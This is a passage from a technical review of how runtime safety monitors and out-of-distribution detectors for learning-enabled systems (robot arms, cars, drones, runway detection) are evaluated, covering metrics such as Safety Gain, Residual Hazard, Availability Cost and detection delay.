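| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

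For the moving box, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but raised timely alarms in only 29% of dangerous episodes. Much of this shortfall is due to the fallback. Stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, presumably because a motionless arm can't keep a moving box on the table. PEDM also raised an alarm in every harmless episode with that box.

The heavy box shows how an average can hide differences between detectors. S-KNN's AUROC was only 0.02 lower than PEDM's, but it gave a timely alarm in 10% of the dangerous episodes, compared with 43% for PEDM. S-KNN scores single states, and a heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to move it. Averaged over the five changes, timely alarms came in 52% of dangerous episodes for S-KNN, 55% for LSTM and 65% for PEDM. In episodes that were not dangerous, S-KNN raised alarms 85% of the time, LSTM 84% and PEDM 81%. Haider and colleagues conclude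 that OOD detection is sensitive but cannot distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones.

Because late alarms count as misses, the rate of timely alarms is close to hazard coverage, ds. But no detector triggered the fallback in the experiment. The researchers ended their search at the first stopping time they found that worked, and assumed that any earlier stop would work too. They also didn't run the fallback in harmless episodes, so the experiment doesn't measure q.

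### Predicting the violation directly

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose predicting harm instead of detecting OOD data. In their first experiment, they trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart. They then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations of each setting. In many settings the cart's movements became very unlike those in training, but the controller still kept the pole upright, so an OOD alarm would have interrupted it unnecessarily.

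Their monitor starts from a safety specification, a precise statement of what must remain true. For two simulated cars, the specification is that the car stays more than a distance c from every obstacle over the next five steps. This gives a safety margin:

Margin = (smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five steps) − c

The car violates the specification if the margin isn't positive. A neural network predicts the car's next positions. The monitor uses them to calculate a predicted margin, subtracts an allowance for prediction error, and raises an alarm if the result is below zero. Suppose c is 0.3 metres and the network predicts that the car will come within 0.5 metres of a wall, so the predicted margin is 0.2 metres. The monitor raises no alarm if the allowance is 0.1 metres, but it does if the allowance is 0.25 metres.

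The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts to recent errors. The researchers aimed for the network to overestimate the margin by more than the allowance in only 10% of steps. The method sets the allowance at the (1 − δₜ) quantile of past errors and updates δₜ after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005(0.1 − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Each excess lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which raises the allowance, and each step without one raises δₜ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one step in ten has an excess. This works even if the new data look nothing like the training data, but it guarantees only the long-run average rate of excesses. They could cluster at the most dangerous moments, and in the experiments the share of runs that met the specification dropped suddenly at places such as sharp corners.

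A large allowance causes false alarms, so the monitor also trains new predictors on the movements it predicted badly. In the first test, a small car drove through corridors with 5 of its 21 lidar rays missing. Using the predicted margin alone, the monitor caught 48% of violations. The allowance raised this to 56%, and the extra training raised it to 94%. Alarms then came an average of 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible five. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 100% to 76%. In the second test, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle met up to five. The share of violations caught rose from 82% to 98%, and precision fell from 71% to 59%.

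These results support predicting violations, but Lin and colleagues didn't run an OOD detector on the same tasks, so they can't say how much better their monitor is. They also didn't test a mitigation, which leaves open whether five steps are enough to prevent a collision. The most important limitation is that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. It can therefore handle unfamiliar movements, but in the foggy street the car may not detect where the pedestrian is.

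### The case for keeping OOD labels

OOD labels are easy to get, because a researcher who adds images from another dataset or blurs existing ones knows the label without running a model. An error label requires the correct answer for each input, and a harm label requires knowing how the run would have ended without the detector. An evaluator can learn that by repeating the run with the detector switched off, but this usually requires a simulator.

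Harm labels can take a lot of work to produce. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline, and a simple controller steers. The researchers calculated every starting state from which this controller would take the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds, and labelled images from those states as dangerous. They used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states, with a simulated image for each state, and repeated the calculation for every combination of three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions. This required about 12 million images.

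The labels did contain information that OOD labels lack. A classifier trained on 240,000 labelled images recognised 90% to 97% of dangerous images at a new time of day and at two new airports. It flagged images near the runway's edge in daylight but not similar images at night, when the runway lights help the network estimate the aircraft's position. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) also uses such calculations to label images automatically, including failures that go beyond errors of the vision module.

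However, these labels apply to one network and one controller. If the developer retrains the network, an image that was dangerous may become safe, and the labels have to be recalculated. OOD labels stay valid after retraining as long as the training data stay the same, so they are useful for comparing detectors across many models, or before the final model exists. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) deliberately separates the detector from the model's errors. An alarm then means that the input doesn't come from the source distribution, so the model's output may be unreliable.

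A simulator also can't label a hazard that nobody has put into it. The taxiing model has a constant speed of 5 metres per second and no term for a slippery surface, so it would never label an image dangerous because of ice. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's environment that affects its reliability. An OOD detector may flag a strange scene even if nobody predicted how it could cause harm. That is probably the strongest reason to keep one, though detection isn't guaranteed. An image-based detector would also miss the black ice in the crossing example.

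Tests with OOD labels have a similar problem, because researchers choose the OOD data. *A Less Biased Evaluation* warns that the traditional approach of fitting a detector to known outliers may overestimate how well the detector recognises other outliers. It proposes fitting the detector with one OOD dataset and testing it on different ones.

Rejecting a correct answer on an OOD input is also not always needless. At a brightness factor of 3, the ResNet was right 55% of the time. An error label counts rejecting any of those correct answers as a mistake, but a developer who can't tell them apart from the 45% that are wrong may sensibly reject them all. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) supports considering both whether the model is wrong and whether the input is OOD. It proves that, under several formulations of the problem, the best strategy has to trade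 off detecting misclassified inputs against separating familiar inputs from OOD ones. Combining two scores improved the performance of two existing detectors.

### Operating-domain, OOD and OMS monitors

Dario and colleagues keep both ideas by giving each its own monitor, and add a third monitor for the operational design domain. They distinguish the monitors by what each is meant to detect and which data it uses.

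| Monitor | What it looks for | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain | Conditions the engineers did not design the system for | The input and other sensors, such as GPS |
| OOD | Inputs within the design domain that differ from the training data | The input, and possibly data about how it was recorded |
| OMS | Signs that the model is making an error | The model's internal values or output |

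Under this division, many well-known "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors, including all six that Guérin and colleagues compared. Dario and colleagues reason that an unusual activation may mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that the model has misread a familiar one. A monitor that uses only the input avoids this ambiguity, which could help in choosing a mitigation. A backup camera may solve the problem if the first image is blurred, but it is less likely to help if the model misreads clear images.

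Guérin and colleagues use "OOD" and "OMS" for ways of evaluating any detector, while Dario and colleagues also use them for types of detector. A monitor designed as an OOD monitor can therefore still be scored against the model's errors. Dario and colleagues do this in their runway study, where the OOD monitor caught far more of the errors than the OMS monitor on most of the corrupted images. Their score covers only the model's errors on single images, so it doesn't show which of those errors would have led to a bad landing.

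## Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin and colleagues score what happens after a prediction, which OOD labels and error labels don't cover. They give one score for safety and one for the system's mission, and compare both with and without the detector, which they call a monitor. Safety Gain measures the harm that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard the harm that remains, and Availability Cost the useful work lost.

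### Rewards and returns

At every time step, a safety reward assigns a number to the state of the system and its surroundings, with lower numbers for more dangerous states. A mission reward measures progress on the mission in the same way. Designers choose the mission reward, while the safety reward should follow from a safety analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and how bad it would be.

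A prediction can have effects long after the model makes it, so the metrics add up the rewards. The return of a prediction at step t is the sum of the rewards from the next step to the last step of the run, T:

Return = r(t + 1) + r(t + 2) + … + r(T)

Safety and the mission have separate returns. The invented example below has two runs of five steps. A car earns one mission point only for each step in which it moves, and loses one safety point for a collision.

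| | Run with a pedestrian | Run on an empty street |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Moves for 3 steps, then hits the pedestrian: mission 3, safety −1 | Moves for 5 steps: mission 5, safety 0 |
| Model with monitor | Moves for 2 steps, then stops for good: mission 2, safety 0 | Moves for 1 step, then stops for good: mission 1, safety 0 |
| Perfect model | Stops for 1 step and drives on: mission 4, safety 0 | Moves for 5 steps: mission 5, safety 0 |

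### The three definitions

Let S₀(x) be the safety return after input x with the model alone, S₁(x) the return with the monitor added, and S*(x) the return with a perfect model, which always gives the correct output. M₀(x) and M₁(x) are the mission returns without and with the monitor. Each input is weighted by p(x), its probability in use:

Safety Gain = ∫ p(x) [S₁(x) − S₀(x)] dx

Residual Hazard = ∫ p(x) [S*(x) − S₁(x)] dx

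Availability Cost = ∫ p(x) [M₀(x) − M₁(x)] dx

If the two runs in the example are equally likely and the returns are taken from the start of each run, Safety Gain is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 and Residual Hazard is 0. Availability Cost is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 steps, or half the length of a five-step run.

When Safety Gain and Residual Hazard are added, S₁(x) cancels:

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = ∫ p(x) [S*(x) − S₀(x)] dx

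The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored model. It doesn't depend on the monitor, so the harm removed and the harm left add up to the same total for every monitor.

Guerin and colleagues assume that the system acts safely and completes its mission whenever the model is right. A car that slides on black ice after a correct prediction violates this assumption. Residual Hazard doesn't count the crash, even though someone may be hurt, because a perfect model would crash there too. Without such cases, and if a run scores 1 when it ends safely and 0 when it ends in harm, Residual Hazard is the pipeline's harm rate and Safety Gain is h minus that rate.

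### Estimates from a test set

Nobody can calculate these integrals for a real car. The future after each input depends on traffic, weather and other people, and the boundaries of the operating domain are rarely known exactly. Guerin and colleagues therefore replace the true returns with approximations and the integral with an average over n labelled test inputs. For example:

Safety Gain ≈ (1/n) × the sum of [S₁(xᵢ) − S₀(xᵢ)] over all n inputs

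The labels provide the outputs of the perfect model. For the model alone, the evaluator uses a monitor that never raises an alarm.

This average gives every test input equal weight, so it is accurate only if the test set resembles real use. The results also apply only to the model and operating domain tested. Guerin and colleagues doubt that a realistic evaluation for safety-critical systems could be independent of either.

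### Where perfect mitigation enters

The approximate returns contain the assumptions about mitigation. The usual evaluation of a classifier's monitor assumes perfect mitigation by giving every alarm a safety return of 1, so Safety Gain equals recall times the error rate. Availability Cost is then the share of all inputs that are classified correctly but flagged, which equals the false positive rate times the share of correct outputs.

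Using s and q from the harm formula removes the assumption. An alarm on a wrong output is then worth s, the chance that the mitigation works, and an alarm on a correct output is worth 1 − q, the chance that it does no damage. The new Safety Gain follows from the two published numbers:

Adjusted Safety Gain = s × Safety Gain − q × Availability Cost

Here s and q apply to single inputs, not whole runs. The adjustment is crude because it uses the same s and q for every alarm, but it can turn an apparent gain into a loss. Without it, Safety Gain is never negative, and even random alarms produce a positive value.

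An experiment by Guerin and colleagues illustrates the problem. They trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and tested two monitors on normal images and images with altered brightness. One monitor used features from the classifier, and the other used features from a separately trained autoencoder. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their results.

| Source of features | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
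|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The classifier-based monitor has a positive Safety Gain, but it rejected errors no more often than correct answers. Discarding 23% of the images at random would give almost the same three values. A Safety Gain calculated this way therefore needs to be compared with the gain from random alarms at the same rate.

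### The pedestrian study

The simulated street experiment shows how basing returns on events changes the evaluation. Guerin and colleagues built the street in CARLA, a driving simulator, and used YOLOv5, a standard object-detection network, to find pedestrians. They injected 12 kinds of image fault, most at several intensities, which gave 53 runs of 220 frames each. They then scored the same monitor in two ways.

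| What counts as harm | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object-detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first row, a frame counts as an error if the network misses an object or draws a box where there is no object. An alarm on such a frame receives full safety credit, and a needless alarm loses only that frame.

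The second row uses the simulator's record of what happened. The mission reward for a frame is 1 if the car is moving and 0 if it is stationary. The safety reward is −1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The reported values correspond to eight accidents in 53 runs without the monitor, and the monitor prevented four of those accidents. With only eight accidents, preventing one more or one fewer would change the share prevented by 12.5 percentage points.

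Even the second row assumes nearly perfect mitigation. The car stops instantly, so s is close to 1. q is 0 because only a collision with the pedestrian counts as harm, so a car hit from behind after a needless stop would count as safe. The four remaining accidents can't be due to slow braking, so presumably no alarm came before those collisions. If the same alarms had triggered brakes that needed time to work, Residual Hazard would have been the same or higher.

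The Availability Cost of 0.800 reflects the rule that a car stays stopped once it has braked. On average, the monitored car lost 176 of the 220 frames of driving time, so it moved for at most 44. Under this rule, a car that stops needlessly at frame 20 loses the remaining 200 frames. If it could check again after 10 frames and drive on, it would lose only those 10.

The rule may also have increased Safety Gain. A car that stops needlessly at frame 20 can't hit a pedestrian who steps out at frame 100, so an accident the monitor prevented by chance still counts in its favor. It is unclear how many of the four prevented accidents involved an alarm about the actual danger, because the evaluation neither applied a restriction like the two-second limit that Terrosi and colleagues used nor let the car drive on after a false alarm.

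### The drone-landing study

For the drone-landing test, Guerin and colleagues used 420 images, consisting of 70 original aerial images and five altered versions of each, one for each kind of disturbance. Availability Cost doesn't apply to this test because an emergency landing is meant to protect people, not to complete a mission.

| What the evaluation scores | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard |
|---|---|---|
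| Whether the monitor rejects unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| The zone where the drone would land | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The drop from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference because the rows use different scales. The first row's values appear to be shares of the unsafe zones, which would make 0.805 the monitor's recall. They add up to 1, and averages over all candidate zones would do so only if every zone were unsafe, which was not the case. In the second row, the monitor removed 0.108 of a total hazard of 0.320, or 34%.

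An earlier paper, *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), shows how much rejecting good zones can reduce the safety gain. It measures the hazard of each zone from the correct labels. A zone that contains any road, vehicle or building has a hazard of 1. Other zones have a hazard of at most 0.5, depending on what covers them: 0.5 for trees, about 0.17 for people and 0 for grass. The network ranks the candidate zones, and the monitor checks them in that order until it accepts one.

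Suppose the network picks a meadow with a hazard of 0, but the monitor wrongly rejects it and accepts the next candidate, a group of trees with a hazard of 0.5. Safety Gain for this image is −0.5. If there were no other candidate and the drone had to parachute onto a road, Safety Gain would be −1. On another image, the network might pick a zone with a road at its edge. If the monitor rejects that zone and the drone lands in a meadow instead, Safety Gain is +1. The monitor's Safety Gain is the average over all images. It is negative if the losses outweigh the gains, but none of the averages in the study was negative.

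The researchers also tested a stricter version of the monitor. It treats a pixel as unsafe if the network gives substantial probability to two categories that differ in risk, such as tree and road. The table compares the two versions under four of the six image conditions.

| Images | Version | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Basic | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
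| Unaltered | Strict | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 |
| Altered brightness | Basic | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Altered brightness | Strict | 93.0% | 25.1% | 0.164 |
| Shifted pixels | Basic | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | Strict | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur | Basic | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
| Motion blur | Strict | 96.6% | 53.7% | 0.016 |

The strict version had higher recall under all six conditions, but its Safety Gain was higher only for altered brightness. For shifted pixels, it rejected 11 percentage points more of the unsafe zones than the basic version did, but its Safety Gain was less than half as large. The basic version had its highest recall on blurred images, but its Safety Gain was lowest there because it also rejected half of the safe zones. A developer who chose between these monitors by recall would usually have chosen the one that led to worse landings.

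The result also depends on the baseline. On unaltered images, letting the network choose a landing zone reduced the hazard by 0.502 compared with opening the parachute on the spot, and adding the basic monitor reduced it by another 0.144. The monitor's Safety Gain of 0.144 is relevant to deciding whether to add it to the network, while the total reduction of 0.646 is relevant to deciding whether to install the landing system at all.

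The hazard score doesn't include time, so two monitors that choose the same zones have the same Safety Gain even if one takes too long for the drone to wait. A third variant ran the network 10 times on each candidate, with random parts of it switched off, to measure how much its answers varied. It added 24 to 47 seconds per image, compared with 0.5 to 2.6 seconds for the basic version, and had little effect on the gain. The researchers note that a slow choice can be dangerous because it increases the risk of a collision or a power failure.

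### The runway-detection study

Dario and colleagues used the three metrics to evaluate their runway monitors, separately and in combination. Their test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. A prediction counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box that overlapped the correct one too little. They set a strict overlap limit, requiring the shared area to be at least 70% of the total area covered by the two boxes. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

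| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating-domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. Availability Cost is a share of all images, so they rejected 39% of the correct predictions.

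Dario and colleagues count every rejection of a wrong prediction as hazard removed and apply no safety penalty for rejecting a correct one, so they assume perfect mitigation. They don't model what the aircraft does after a rejection or measure any landings. The baseline hazard of 0.202 is the share of images with an error.

Even with perfect mitigation, the three monitors did only slightly better than random rejection. They rejected 41% of all images and achieved a Safety Gain of 0.097, while rejecting the same share at random would give 0.082. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance on its own. The comparison with chance is somewhat unfair to the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its specified conditions whether or not the model is right.

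Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. The separate gains sum to 0.127, about a quarter of which was lost to overlap. If three monitors with the same individual recall rejected images independently of one another, they would catch about 51% of the errors, slightly more than these did. The combined gain is therefore consistent with monitors that detect different problems, but monitors that don't specialise in this way could also produce it.

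The researchers also tested 15 corrupted versions of the images, with changes such as blur, fog and noise. On six of them, the OOD monitor had a Residual Hazard of 0.000, but Safety Gain and Availability Cost added up to at least 0.998, so it rejected practically every image. Whether this is safe depends entirely on how the aircraft lands without the runway detector. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice, but they describe their monitored system's overall availability as insufficient for safety-critical use.

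### Using the identity to check results

For a given model and test set, Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor. They do in the runway results, where each row adds up to 0.202. The two classifier monitors also pass this check, with sums of 0.324 and 0.325.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* compares five monitors for a network that detects cars, including one that uses readable rules about weather, scene and lighting and one that raises alarms at random. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for each monitor, but the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475 when every missed object counts as an error. They also differ when only hazardous misses count. The monitors' scores may therefore not be comparable. The study also doesn't measure outcomes. It gives every alarm a safety return of 1 and assumes that every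 hazardous miss leads to a crash.

Its results for hazardous misses still show that a small average can depend on very few images. The total hazard was about 0.005, or roughly a dozen test images. The rule-based monitor had a Safety Gain of 0, so it caught none of the hazardous misses, although its Availability Cost was only 0.032. A neural-network monitor had the highest Safety Gain, 0.0048, with an Availability Cost of 0.769. Under the adjusted formula, that gain would be cancelled if harm followed just 0.6% of the monitor's needless alarms, even if its correct alarms always prevented a crash.

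### Choosing the rewards

The metrics cover only what the rewards include. Choosing a safety return for a perception error requires knowing how the error would affect the whole system, which Ferreira and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Evaluators therefore have to simplify, and some simplifications favour a particular kind of monitor.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications on driving systems that learn by trial and error. Most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks. The researchers say their insights also apply to performance metrics, and the same three checks are useful here.

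One check is whether a reward encourages a behaviour instead of measuring its result. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly included such rewards, such as those for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Giving every alarm a safety return of 1 has the same fault, because it rewards the alarm whether or not anyone is safer.

Another question is whether the rewards rank outcomes as people would. In the drone study, the researchers assign a lower hazard to landing among people than to landing in trees, because a parachute slows the drone and treetops hide what is below them. Someone who expects the parachute to fail occasionally might reverse the order, which could change which monitor has the higher Safety Gain. The researchers say that other applications might need different values.

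The remaining check is for risk tolerance. Knox and colleagues assess it by finding the point at which a reward function assigns equal value to taking a risk and avoiding it. For a car, this could mean asking how many successful drives make up for one crash. Keeping Safety Gain and Availability Cost separate avoids building the answer into a single score, but a developer still needs an answer to choose a monitor.

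Averaging can also hide severe harm. Suppose one monitor improves 200 of 1,000 drone landings by 0.1 each but turns 10 good landings into landings on a road, losing 1 each. Its Safety Gain is (20 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.01. Another monitor improves 100 of the 1,000 landings by 0.1 each and makes none worse, so its Safety Gain is also 0.01. Few people would consider the two equally safe. An evaluator can show the difference by reporting harms prevented and harms caused separately, along with the worst outcomes.

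### Trading safety against availability

In the pedestrian study, the monitor reduced accidents by 0.075 per run but also reduced availability by 0.800 of a run. If preventing one accident is worth w complete runs, the monitor is better than no monitor when w is above about 11 (0.800/0.075). Most people would value a pedestrian's safety at far more than 11 runs, so the monitor seems worth having.

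However, a car that never moves would prevent all the accidents, for a Safety Gain of 0.15, and its Availability Cost would be at most 1. It scores better than the monitor whenever w is above about 2.7, so any value of w that justifies the monitor is an even stronger reason to leave the car parked. This result comes from a test in which 15% of runs end in an accident, a rate at which nobody should drive the car. Hazardous runs and image faults would both be much rarer in ordinary use, which would change both metrics. An evaluator has to weight the runs by how often they occur in use, as p(x) does in the original definitions, to decide whether a monitor is worth its Availability Cost.

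Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, combine the benefits and costs of alarms into one price. They studied two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The mitigation stops the arm, resets the scene and starts again. A reset costs 1 unit, and time is priced so that a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. All the failures were attempts that ran out of time at step 220, so a correct alarm saves only the time that the arm would have wasted. A needless alarm costs a reset and another attempt. In terms of h and d, with failure as the hazard, the highest affordable rate of needless alarms is:

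Break-even a = h/(1 − h) × d × (cost of the time saved) / (cost of a needless reset)

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts on a set of altered tasks. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress caught 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133. Each correct alarm saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 units, while each needless alarm cost about 1.24 units. The monitor would therefore break even if it raised needless alarms in about 1% of successful attempts. It raised them in 7.25%, and using it increased the cost of each completed task by 0.0835 units. Even an ideal detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even with needless alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, depending on the model and on when the alarms came.

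The researchers tested real monitors in 15 combinations of monitor and test set. Five of the usual criteria for detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but no monitor clearly cost less than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. In five combinations, the monitor beat random alarms raised at the same rate, but so did a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor. Beating chance is therefore a necessary test for a monitor but not a sufficient one.

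These results depend on how steps and resets are weighted and on how often the robot fails. On a weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT that failed in 34% of attempts, one monitor slightly reduced the total loss. Counting a typical successful attempt as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets didn't make the progress monitor worthwhile. A timeout in a simulator does no harm, but if some failures damaged the robot or injured a person, a correct alarm could prevent a loss much greater than 87 steps, and a higher rate of needless alarms would be acceptable.

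When the same alarms triggered a scripted recovery movement instead of a reset, the monitors' extra cost compared with never intervening fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even then, results on the two main test sets did not show that any real monitor saved more than it cost.

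## Automatic fallbacks and the time they need

An automatic fallback doesn't wait for a person, so it can start within a fraction of a second of an alarm, but even that can be too late. In the harm formula, s covers everything that happens after an alarm in a hazardous run and is the chance that the mitigation prevents the harm. The same low value of s can result from a late alarm, a slow switch or an unsuitable action, and each needs a different remedy.

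### The time budget of an alarm

An alarm can prevent harm only if:

Detection delay + switching time + action time < time left before harm

The time left runs from when the hazard first becomes detectable until harm would occur if the system carried on as before. The detection delay is the part of this time before the alarm. The switching time runs from the alarm to the start of the action and includes steps such as choosing a fallback, computing a path or building up brake pressure. The action time is how long the action itself takes.

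Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. Without braking, it would hit the obstacle after 1.44 seconds. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs v²/(2a), or 16.1 metres, to stop. The action time to use in the condition is the 1.16 seconds the car would take to cover those 16.1 metres at its initial speed. Braking actually lasts 2.3 seconds, but the car is slowing down during that time, which postpones the collision. This leaves 1.44 − 1.16 = 0.28 seconds for detection and switching together.

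| Delay before braking starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | The car stops after 17.5 m, 2.5 m short of the obstacle |
| 0.3 s | It hits the obstacle at about 6 km/h |
| 0.5 s | It hits at about 22 km/h |
| 1.0 s | It hits at about 39 km/h |
| 1.44 s or more | It hits at 50 km/h |

If two detectors flag a hazard with delays of 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, and only the faster one prevents the collision, both detections still count equally toward recall.

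The slower alarm still has some value. At 22 km/h, the car has about 19% of the kinetic energy it had at 50 km/h, so the crash is likely to do much less damage. An evaluation would miss this benefit if it recorded only whether a collision occurred and not the impact speed.

The time available for detection and switching falls quickly as speed rises. At 30 km/h, the car has 1.7 seconds. Above about 56 km/h, its braking distance is longer than 20 metres, so no detector is fast enough. The same is true at 50 km/h on a wet road if the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, because it then needs 24 metres to stop. Rain can both make an image unfamiliar and lengthen the braking distance, so a value of s measured on dry roads may be too high for the conditions in which the detector is most needed.

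### Why frame-level scores hide late alarms

Many evaluations calculate the AUROC over individual frames. The result doesn't depend on the order of the frames, although the order determines when the alarm comes.

A camera that records 10 frames per second might capture 14 frames as the car approaches the obstacle. Suppose detector A gives high scores to the first ten frames and low scores to the rest, while detector B gives low scores to the first four and high scores to the rest. If they score all the hazard-free frames identically, they have the same AUROC, and at a threshold between the high and low scores both have a recall of 10 out of 14. But B's first alarm comes 0.4 seconds after A's. If the brakes respond at once, A's car stops in time and B's hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h.

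Detection delay is the time from the start of a hazard to the first alarm after it. Unlike the AUROC, it requires a threshold, and it is easy to misread without the false alarm rate at that threshold, because a detector that raises an alarm on every frame has a delay of zero. The evaluator also has to decide what to record if no alarm comes. Finally, the evaluator has to specify when the hazard began, which is simple for a fault injected by a researcher but harder for fog that thickens over several minutes.

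Timing can also inflate the AUROC. A detector's scores may rise during a run even if nothing goes wrong, perhaps because the system spends the end of the run in states that were rare in the detector's training data. If all the faulty frames come from late in the run and all the normal ones from early in it, this rise increases the AUROC even if the detector doesn't respond to the fault. A matched-time score prevents this by comparing each frame after the fault with a frame from the same point in a fault-free run.

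### Detection delay in OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports both measures for detectors that monitor a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent lands a small craft in LunarLander, a simulation in which it fires one of three engines or none at each step. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes and tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes for each kind. They added five of the faults to recorded flights. The other four, including a stuck control, acted during the flight, so the agent's reactions affected what happened next.

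Every fault started at step 166 of an episode that could last 500 steps. If a detector never raised an alarm after that, the researchers recorded the maximum delay of 334 steps.

They also scored fault-free flights as if a fault had started at step 166. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.81 on these flights, although there was no fault to detect. On the flights with faults, its average AUROC was 0.90 when calculated the ordinary way but 0.54 with matched times, so almost all of its apparent performance came from the drift in its scores.

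PEDM, which also did best on average in Haider and colleagues' robot-arm test, had the highest matched-time AUROC, at 0.874, and a mean delay of 272 steps. Another detector, which summarises the last few steps with simple statistics such as averages and slopes, had an AUROC of 0.839 and a mean delay of 49 steps. The table shows five of the faults. "Density" measures how common a state was in normal flights, "distance" measures how far it is from the average normal state, and "cumulative sum" adds up small deviations over time.

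| Fault | Highest matched-time AUROC | Mean delay of that detector | Shortest mean delay | AUROC of that detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 (statistics) | 0.1 steps | 0.1 steps (statistics) | 0.999 |
| Engine command sticks | 0.919 (density) | 45 steps | 32 steps (distance) | 0.889 |
| Every movement is larger than it should be | 0.927 (PEDM) | 297 steps | 27 steps (statistics) | 0.899 |
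| Movements grow gradually larger | 0.869 (PEDM) | 326 steps | 81 steps (statistics) | 0.799 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 (PEDM) | 334 steps | 146 steps (cumulative sum) | 0.470 |

For enlarged movements, a developer who chose PEDM for its AUROC, which is 0.028 higher, would wait 270 steps longer for the alarm. The alarm comes later because the researchers set the threshold at the highest score PEDM gave to any normal transition held out for calibration. After the fault, many of PEDM's scores were higher than those at the same moment of a normal flight but still below the threshold. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms but more false ones, so the long delay comes partly from this rule rather than from the model behind the detector.

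The short delays may also be misleading. The cumulative-sum detector was the fastest on the last fault in the table, but its AUROC of 0.470 is slightly worse than guessing. Its alarms may therefore have had little to do with the fault. The published false positive rates can't show whether this is so, because they apply to a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps, while the delays apply to each detector's own calibrated threshold. A mean delay also mixes late alarms with missing ones. A mean of 167 steps could describe a detector that always needs half the available time, or one that raises an alarm immediately in half of the episodes and never in the rest.

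OOD-RL-Bench does not run any mitigation. The detectors score each flight after it has ended, and Mittag and colleagues caution that their results don't represent a complete system that responds to faults in real time. They also don't report how long the lander had before a crash, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an alarm after 49 steps would have been early enough. Their figures come from one simulated environment and one trained agent.

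### States from which recovery is possible

The Simplex architecture defines the time budget as a limit on the system's state. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that controller can prevent harm.

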